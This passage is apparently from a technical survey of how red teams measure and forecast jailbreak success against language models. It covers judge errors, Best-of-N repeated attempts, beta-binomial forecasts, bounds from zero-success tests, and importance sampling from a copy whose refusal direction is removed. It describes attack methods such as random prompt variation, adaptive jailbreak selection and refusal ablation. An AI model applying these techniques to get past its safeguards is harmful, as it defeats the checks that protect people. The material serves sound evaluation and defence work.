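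One study used 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models, all of which a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful. The human labels agreed with the classifier in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. This result applies only to answers that are hard to grade, because the first classifier had already removed the obvious refusals. The same judges would be right much more often across a whole test. The study also could not measure how many jailbreaks the first classifier had missed.

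Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on several requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Franco's rule that four of five language models must confirm a jailbreak may work better, since those models came from five different companies, but their agreement alone doesn't prove they were right.

### Reconstructing the question from the answer

Davis and colleagues propose a judge in which a language model sees only the answer and reconstructs the request that its content would satisfy, ignoring anything the answer merely repeats or refuses to provide. If the remaining content satisfies no request, the attempt counts as a failure. Otherwise, the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for a different action or outcome. In each of five separate comparisons, it sees the original request, the reconstruction and one decoy, and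 decides whether the reconstruction, the decoy or neither asks for the same thing as the original. The attempt counts as a jailbreak if the model picks the reconstruction at least three times.

The method hardly ever scores a refusal as a jailbreak. On human-labelled refusals, its average error was at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.30 for the StrongREJECT rubric when the same small models applied it. But it misses many real jailbreaks, often because an answer could fit several requests. Its average error was 0.43 on answers that fulfilled the request and 0.52 on those that only partly fulfilled it, compared with 0.63 and 0.67 for the rubric.

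Davis and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on which language model does the judging. With a plain yes-or-no question, the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% across three models. With the reconstruction test, it ranged from 36% to 48%. The judging model also took part in the attacks, and the team ran new attacks for each model, so some of the spread with the yes-or-no question may reflect differences in the attacks. Consistent judgments can also be inaccurate, since a judge that rejected every answer would be perfectly consistent. The reconstruction test suits someone who wants confidence that a reported jailbreak is real, but its rates will usually be too low.

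### What a tester should publish

The first requirement is a human-labelled sample from the test itself. FAR.AI provides one for its leaderboard, where an answer counts as a jailbreak only if it passes three automated checks. Timm and colleagues labelled 600 attempts and found that the judge had an overall false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

These figures depend on how the tester draws the sample. For the two models that were easier to jailbreak, FAR.AI chose equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures. If judged successes make up less than half of the full test, the sample contains too few judged failures, where missed jailbreaks are found, and the miss rate comes out too low. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *ScopeBench*, a paper on testing whether AI agents stay within the limits of a security assignment. An expert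 labelled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names. The team then weighted the results to match the proportions of flagged and cleared runs in the full test.

Chouldechova and colleagues want error rates for each model and attack, and they use an example to show why. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 90% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones on the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second, the measured success rates will be 60% and 46%. In FAR.AI's grading, the false positive rate was 7.6% for chemical weapons and below 3% in every other subject, and the share of missed jailbreaks ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology.

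Such differences can determine whether a jailbreak appears in the results. With a miss rate of 33%, a biology technique that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI still recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, so the judge probably misses fewer answers for some techniques than for others. The leaderboard may still undercount universal jailbreaks.

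Finally, the confidence interval should include uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the tester has *n* judged answers, with an observed rate *q*, and human labels for *m*₁ real jailbreaks and *m*₀ failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁]/(TPR − FPR)².

Running more attacks shrinks only the first term. When jailbreaks are rare, α² is tiny, so the tester should put most of the labelling effort into failures.

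In the tests by Caldwell and colleagues, correcting for grading errors raised one model's share of runs that stayed within limits from 70.0% to 77.4% and widened the interval from 57–82% to 63–91%. With intervals this wide, a small difference between two systems can go undetected. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares two versions of a test and reports an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points for the corrected difference, which is too wide to tell which version had the higher rate.

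## Repeated attempts: measuring and extrapolating success

An attacker who meets a refusal can try again. As the temperature experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues showed, the same average success rate can lead to different results over many attempts, depending on how the successes are spread over the requests. In each of the three test sets below, an average of 1% of independent attempts succeed:

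| Success rate of the requests | Requests jailbroken within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 2% for half of them, zero for the rest | 43% | 50% |
| 100% for one in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% |

For a given average, ASR@N is highest when all requests are equally hard. Putting the average rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* therefore gives an upper limit. The correct calculation applies the formula to each request's own rate, *pᵢ*, and then takes the average:

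ASR@N = average over all requests of [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*].

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, compared two defences for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, by making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests against each defence. The first defence stopped 99.8% of the attempts and the second 95.6%, so about 20 attempts got past the first and about 440 past the second. Yet at least one attempt succeeded for 12 requests under the first defence and for 10 under the second. The difference of two requests means little, but the first defence did not protect more requests even though it let through far fewer attempts.

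### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that sends randomly varied versions of a request until one works, without using the refusals to guide later attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when each was sent once without variation. With varied prompts, 41% of the requests succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 89% succeeded within 10,000 attempts.

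Newer models have long since replaced these two, but the shape of the curve still matters. For most models it followed a *power law*:

−log(ASR@N) = *aN*^(−*b*).

When most requests have been jailbroken, −log(ASR@N) is close to the share that have not. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts that share by about the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text prompts, the average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

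Some curves flattened because of the testing procedure rather than the models. The program stopped working on a request once its judge reported a success. When people later rejected some of those successes, the requests were counted as failures even though they had not received their remaining attempts.

The overall success rate rises slowly and regularly, even though the chance that all *N* attempts at a single request fail, (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*, shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the slow rise to the hardest requests. After *N* attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with success rates below about 1/*N*. If the share of requests with rates below *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, the unbroken share falls in proportion to *N*^(−*b*), which is a power law. Success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than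 a power law, which fits this explanation, because Best-of-N broke every request within the budget and so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the rise.

Some requests are harder regardless of the model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. The choice of test requests can therefore change how steeply the curve rises as well as where it starts.

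### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

A tester who has made 100 attempts at every request can measure ASR@N directly for any *N* up to 100. If two of the attempts at one request succeeded, a random ten of the 100 will include at least one success with probability 1 − C(98, 10)/C(100, 10), or 19%, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaging this probability over all requests gives ASR@10.

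The tester has to extrapolate beyond 100 attempts. The simple method estimates the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the request's observed success rate. This goes wrong for requests that never succeeded in testing. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts. The simple method would then predict that it never succeeds, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is more than 99%.

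*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating the spread of difficulty across the whole set. Its method, SABER, assumes that the requests' success rates follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density at a rate θ is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1), and the average rate is α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have rates close to zero.

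The next step is to fit α and β to the test results. If a request's rate comes from this distribution, the probability of *k* successes in *n* attempts is

C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β)/B(α, β),

where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. This is the *beta-binomial* distribution. A program looks for the α and β that make the counts for all the requests, taken together, most probable. Zero successes in 100 attempts then suggest a low rate without implying a rate of exactly zero.

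Averaging the chance of failure, (1 − θ)^*N*, over the fitted distribution gives the forecast. For large *N* it comes to approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average success rate per attempt is about 9%. If every request had that rate, practically all of them would fall within 100 attempts. With the spread that these parameters describe, only about 73% would fall within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000.

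Feng and colleagues got their best results in most cases from a version that starts from the measured ASR@n. Dividing the predicted failure rate at *N* by the one at *n* cancels the term with the gamma functions, which leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(*n*/*N*)^α.

Suppose jailbreaks succeed on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts would multiply the remaining 40% by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, leaving 16%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. With an α of 0.2, it would be only 75%. A larger α thus means that the remaining share shrinks faster. Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.

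They tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three attackers, two target models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve. They then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts, drawn at random. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method.

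Six of the 12 combinations were easy to predict because more than 97% of the requests were jailbroken within 1,000 attempts. SABER kept its advantage in the six harder cases, with an average error of about 2.5 percentage points, against 17.3 for the simple method. Its worst forecast was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for anyone using them to judge a safeguard.

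In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already made beta-binomial forecasts for jailbreaks, mathematics and programming problems. They explain why fitting a straight line to the logarithms, as Hughes and colleagues did, is less reliable. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also hold only for larger numbers of attempts than the tester has made. In their tests, the fitted lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

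Testers also have to decide how to divide a limited number of attempts among requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Adding requests shows more of the spread in difficulty than repeating attempts, which mostly refines the estimated success rates of requests already in the set. Kazdan and colleagues instead use a fixed set of requests and direct more attempts at the ones with the fewest successes, because the hardest requests determine the far end of the curve.

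### When the ranking reverses

An attack can look better than another after one attempt and worse after many. The table compares the three attackers on GPT-4.1 mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. The average per attempt is calculated from the parameters that Feng and colleagues fitted.

| Attack | Average success per attempt | α | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text to add to a request | 27% | 0.16 | 75.2% |
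| Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model that rewrites requests | 20% | 0.99 | 99.97% |
| Random variation, as in Best-of-N | 15% | 0.37 | 92.6% |

ADV-LLM started well ahead of random variation but had fallen behind it by the 15th attempt. Its fitted distribution of success rates across requests has peaks near both 0 and 1, so it succeeded on some requests almost every time and on others hardly ever. More attempts at the first group added nothing. Jailbreak-R1 had few requests with success rates near zero, so more attempts helped on almost every request.

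Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that safety rankings of models can also change when testers sample several answers to a prompt instead of taking only the most likely one. A developer choosing the safer of two models would therefore need to know how many tries an attacker is likely to get.

Testers can also turn the question round and ask how many attempts it takes to break a given share of the requests, τ. Rearranging the anchored formula gives

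*N* ≈ *n* × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted how many attempts it would take to reach a 95% ASR in three cases. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of these cases required extrapolating far beyond the data. In the earlier example, where 60% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and α was 0.4, the formula gives about 18,000 attempts to reach 95%. It would give 6,400 if α were 0.5 and 102,400 if α were 0.3. A small error in α has a large effect because the formula uses 1/α as an exponent. An estimate of ASR at a fixed number of attempts is much more stable.

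### Jailbreaks that have to work again

ASR@N counts one success in N attempts as a full success, even if it was lucky. Hughes and colleagues tested how repeatable their successes were by resending each successful prompt 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time, with model averages ranging from 15% to 46%. At a temperature of zero, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. Best-of-N had succeeded mainly by chance and seldom found a wording that reliably got past the safeguards.

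Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose a stricter standard, counting a prompt as a jailbreak only if it succeeds on all *k* tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the prompt meets this standard with probability *p*^*k*. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 0.1% chance of working all ten times.

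They ran four attacks on five open models and reported that success fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed more than once. Their detailed results show drops of 12 to 24 points between one required success and ten. But the drop vanished when they set the judge's temperature to zero, and they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. The drop therefore measures how often the judge gave different verdicts on borderline answers, and is little evidence of how often a jailbreak prompt stops working. The resending experiment by Hughes and colleagues is better evidence of that, though it involved older models.

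The right criterion depends on what the attacker needs:

| Attacker | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Wants one usable answer and can keep trying | At least one success in *N* attempts |
| Wants harmful text in bulk | Average success per attempt |
| Copies a published prompt and gives up if it fails | Success of that prompt on a single try |
| Sells a jailbreak, or builds it into software that can't retry | Success on all *k* tries |

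Someone who needs help with several steps of a project needs only one success per step if they can retry each step. Applying the last row to them, which requires success every time, would make the assistant look safer than it is. However, "at least one in *N*" assumes that the attacker can recognise the one good answer. A novice can easily do this when the other 99 responses are refusals, but may be no better off than before with 100 plausible sets of instructions, only one of them correct.

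### How far the forecasts can be trusted

SABER assumes that attempts are independent and that each request has a fixed chance of success. The independence assumption fails if the attempts are copies of one another. Zhang and colleagues found that they had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model with its temperature set to zero. The 100 answers differed only through small irregularities in the computation, so they amounted to one attempt repeated. The researchers raised the temperature, reran the whole experiment, and recommended counting the distinct answers to each request. A low count is only a warning, since a working filter may return the same refusal every time.

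Real attackers also learn from earlier answers. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt their prompts in this way, because each refusal then changes the odds of the next attempt. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes attackers that choose from a list of known jailbreaks and learn which ones work. With only the ten weakest jailbreaks left on the list, they still succeeded about 50% of the time on average across 15 models, compared with about 20% for an attacker choosing at random. A forecast based on random variation may therefore understate how often a person or program that learns could succeed with the same number of attempts.

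Account bans reduce the chance that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 2% chance of a ban. The attacker then has only a 34% chance of succeeding before losing the account, no matter how many attempts they are willing to make. Without bans, the chance would approach 100% as attempts increased. Someone who can easily open new accounts regains much of the lost chance, so the effect of bans depends on how well the developer can recognise returning users. The developer may also change the model or its filters during a long series of attempts, in which case the earlier results apply to the old system and not the current one.

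Even with a fixed model and independent attempts, the Beta distribution may not describe the hardest requests. Feng and colleagues tested the fit in their 12 combinations, and it passed in nine, was marginal in one and failed in two. They suggest the combinations that fit poorly had too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

The most direct challenge comes from *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), which made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models and compared the results with forecasts from the first 100. Under a power law, the exponent should settle at a fixed value, but it rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Biroli proposes that difficulty follows a distribution close to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. Beyond the first 100 attempts, forecasts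 from this distribution of the share of requests not yet jailbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while those from SABER's Beta distribution were off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

The practical difference is sometimes small. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, by which point the model was expected to have withstood every attempt on fewer than one request in 1,000. But if the exponent keeps rising, forecasts that hold it fixed would be too low, as SABER's usually were in its own tests.

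Biroli also shows why the far end of a measured curve can mislead. Because a test set is finite, the curve eventually reflects only the hardest request, and the failure rate then falls exponentially with further attempts. In Biroli's data, the switch from a power law to exponential decline came later when the test set was larger. This suggests that the test set causes the switch, which other researchers had reported as a property of the models.

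Neither distribution can correct for a poor judge. On the same answers, Biroli's main judge reported success in 4.4% of cases and the HarmBench classifier in 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's reported successes and 79% of the classifier's. The forecasts stayed accurate with either judge, but most of the successes they predicted for the main judge would be false alarms.

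The forecasts would be too high if some requests could never succeed, because a Beta distribution implies that every request succeeds eventually. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a fraction π of requests has a success rate of exactly zero, and ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. In the earlier example, the standard formula predicts that 94% of requests will succeed within 10,000 attempts. If filters reliably blocked 10% of the requests, the true figure could not exceed 90%. But after 100 attempts, a request that can never succeed looks just like one that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, and a tester may need far more than 10,000 samples to tell them apart.

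## Rare failures: bounds and forecasts from small tests

If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of 0.5%, all 300 attempts would fail 22% of the time.

Statisticians turn such a result into an upper bound. The 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail, is 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in 20. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

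*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, 300 attempts without a success put the upper bound on the success rate at 1%. At that rate, a million attempts would produce 10,000 jailbreaks. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, a tester needs about three million attempts without a success, or about 4.7 million if one succeeds.

Medical researchers faced the same problem with treatments that had not yet harmed anyone. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no complications does not prove the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

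Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to jailbreak tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.6%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass such a test 59% of the time.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a test with no successful jailbreaks favours one success rate over another. Suppose a developer claims to have halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%. A run of 520 failed attempts is nearly 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong support for the claim. Even a single success would favour the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because the higher rate predicts about five successes. But if the claimed cut is from 0.1% to 0.05%, 520 failed attempts are only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is almost no evidence for the claim.

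A failed attempt can be more informative when the attacker is stronger. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against weak safeguards and 10% of the time against strong ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the safeguards are strong rather than weak by nine. To get equally strong evidence that the success rate per prompt had been cut from 0.1% to 0.05%, a tester would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a success. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of safeguards provides no evidence about which kind is in place when it fails, however high its success rate.

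The rule of three assumes independent attempts at requests drawn from the population of interest. If the 300 attempts were ten attempts at each of 30 requests, the test covered only 30 requests, and jailbreaks could still succeed every time on up to about 10% of all requests. Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the judge misses 23.6% of real jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's did, the 1% bound rises to about 1.3%.

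Published success rates of 0% often lack the details needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI ran one task repeatedly, Anthropic counted results by task and allowed 30 tries at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 tries depending on the task's difficulty. If a developer reports 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule, a few successes may have been rounded down.

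### Intervals for a handful of successes

When a few attempts succeed, the simplest 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small counts. With no successes the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width at all, and with two successes in 300 its lower end is negative. Two better methods are in common use:

| Successes in 300 attempts | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
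|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 2 | −0.25% to 1.59% | 0.18% to 2.40% | 0.08% to 2.39% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. It contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, and often in more, so it is wider than necessary. The Wilson interval contains every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains the true rate in close to 95% of tests on average, but in fewer for some rates. For zero successes, both intervals have upper ends above 1% because they allow for 2.5% of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.

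### Kinds of jailbreak not yet seen

A red team that has found many jailbreaks may want to know how many kinds it has missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. In *Good–Turing estimation*, the tester sorts the observations into kinds and divides the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, *s*, by the number of observations, *n*. The result, *s*/*n*, estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind.

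To see why, imagine shuffling the *n* observations and asking whether the last one was new when it arrived. It was new only if its kind occurs once in the sample. Each observation is equally likely to come last, so the probability is *s*/*n*.

Suppose 10,000 attempts produce 200 successful jailbreaks, and 12 techniques account for one success each. The chance that the next successful jailbreak uses a new technique is about 12/200, or 6%, while the chance that the next attempt succeeds with a new technique is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes the second estimate, which counts only the "interesting" kinds but divides by all observations. Neither figure includes further successes with known techniques.

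The estimate can be imprecise. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that its mean squared error is about 0.6/*n* in the worst case. With 200 successes, the typical error could therefore be as large as 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 6% estimate itself. If no technique occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but this would not prove the assistant safe, just as zero successes in 300 attempts would not.

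In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (July 2026) proposed using *s*/*n* to decide when software is ready for release. Their method is for programs that members of the public beta test. Each encounter with a defect counts as an observation, and each distinct defect counts as a kind. They describe *s*/*n* as a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user encounters a defect that testing missed.

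The estimate *s*/*n* is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the mean of *s*/*n* was 29.3% and the mean true probability was 27.7%. But *s*/*n* underestimated the true probability in 47% of the simulated samples, and in 43% when there were 50 encounters. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and point to existing formulas that add a safety margin. Every encounter in this simulation involved a defect, so to get the risk for an ordinary user, *n* would have to include the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

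Applying the method to jailbreaks would require several things that red teams rarely have:

- Records of how often each kind of jailbreak succeeded. A list with one entry per jailbreak is useless here, because every kind then appears exactly once and *s*/*n* is 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas rule out public defect archives for a similar reason.
- A consistent definition of a kind. If every wording counts as its own kind, nearly everything is new, and if all role play is one kind, hardly anything is.
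- Independent encounters. People who copy jailbreaks from the same forum are not independent, and their favourites will crowd out rarer techniques.
- A fixed system and a fixed population of users during the test and after release.

Attackers also differ from beta testers in how they respond to repairs. The method treats a defect hidden behind another as affecting no more people than the visible one did, because only users who get past the first can reach the second. But an attacker whose usual jailbreak stops working may look for another, so fixing one jailbreak can make others more common. The argument about hidden defects does not allow for this.

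### Forecasts from prompts that fail

So far every failed attempt has counted the same, even though a prompt that would work once in 100 tries is much closer to success than one that would work once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast results for many more prompts than were tested. SABER instead forecasts the result of more attempts at the same requests.

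The forecasts start from each prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate *p* by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence and the tester can see the probability the model assigns to each word, a single calculation gives *p* even when it is too small to observe by sampling.

Each probability is then converted to an *elicitation score*,

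ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises and can take any value, so extending a line through the scores never leads to a probability above 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel. For high scores, the share *S* of prompts that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

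log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for ψ gives the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Because the fit is a straight line, each tenfold increase in *n* raises this score by the same amount.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Going from the first to the second divides −log *p* by 1.5, so each further factor of ten does the same:

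| Prompt | −log *p* | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |

A small change in the measurements can change the forecast a lot. The forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would be 0.04 if the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a probability of 0.005, and 0.29 if it had a probability of 0.02. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues still list sensitivity to the particular test set among the method's limits.

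The line can be used for three forecasts. The first is *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, which in the example is about 0.13 for 100,000 prompts. The second is *behaviour frequency*, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. For a threshold of 0.5, this is about one prompt in 47 million in the example.

*Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one success when each of *n* prompts is sampled once:

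1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt works reliably. In the example, the riskiest 1,000 of 100,000 prompts would together produce about five successes, so the aggregate risk is more than 99%, although the best prompt works only 13% of the time.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts on each, and the team measured how likely each prompt was to produce one particular harmful sentence. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

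The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores (the *log-normal* method). This may be the more important difference for a safety test, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If the share within a factor of ten was measured on the same forecasts as this average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

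It did better on behaviour frequency, with average errors of about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, its average error was 1.3 powers of ten and the baseline's was 2.5.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor proxy for a jailbreak, because a model can give the same help in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team therefore sampled between 100 and 500 answers per prompt and checked whether each contained a keyword that an attacker would need to learn. The average error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst test prompt would stay the worst gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. In 75% of the cases where every test prompt stayed below 0.5 but a later one exceeded it, the forecast gave warning. This is the best evidence that the method works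 for jailbreaks, though a keyword can appear in an answer that is wrong or useless.

Red teams can also use the forecasts to plan their work. Jones and colleagues tried to predict whether they would find a more effective prompt by spending a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or on fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, while always picking the option that was more often better would have been correct 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

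### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Estimating a very small elicitation probability by sampling takes a very large number of answers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the simplest form of this problem, using tiny models with one to four layers. They gave the models random strings of text as prompts and estimated how often a particular word would be the most likely next word. They used about four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimate to 65,536 runs of the model, and ordinary sampling with that many runs would nearly always have found nothing.

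*Importance sampling* gave the best results. The tester samples from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the change. If an outcome *x* has probability *P*(*x*) under the original distribution and *Q*(*x*) under the substitute, each occurrence of the event counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) instead of 1. The average of these weights over all samples estimates the original probability.

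In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to harmful answers. They fix the prompt and vary the answer, whereas Wu and Hilton varied the prompt and kept the answer deterministic. Angell and colleagues use a deliberately unsafe copy of the model as the substitute distribution.

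Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe copy does so once in ten. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. If each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as 0.001, and together they add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's correct probability. A tester who took 500 answers from the original model instead would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

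Angell and colleagues make the copy without retraining the model. They average the model's internal activity over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then take the difference to get a direction associated with refusal. Removing some of the activity along that direction as the model writes makes it refuse less. They also blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original model after the first few words. Since refusals usually begin at once, a few words from the copy may be enough to avoid one.

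The copy should not be as unsafe as possible, because harmful answers that the original would almost never write get tiny weights and add little to the estimate. A greater danger is that the copy misses harmful answers that the original does write, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls *under-coverage*. If half of the original's harmful answers were of a type that the copy hardly ever produced, most estimates would be only about half the true value, and the error could not be detected from the samples. Occasionally an answer of that type would appear with an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high. Angell and colleagues use a tenth of their requests to choose the settings that should give the most stable estimates.

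On five small open models, the paper's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison used 10,000 answers per request and left out requests that produced no harmful answers, so it can't confirm the paper's smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

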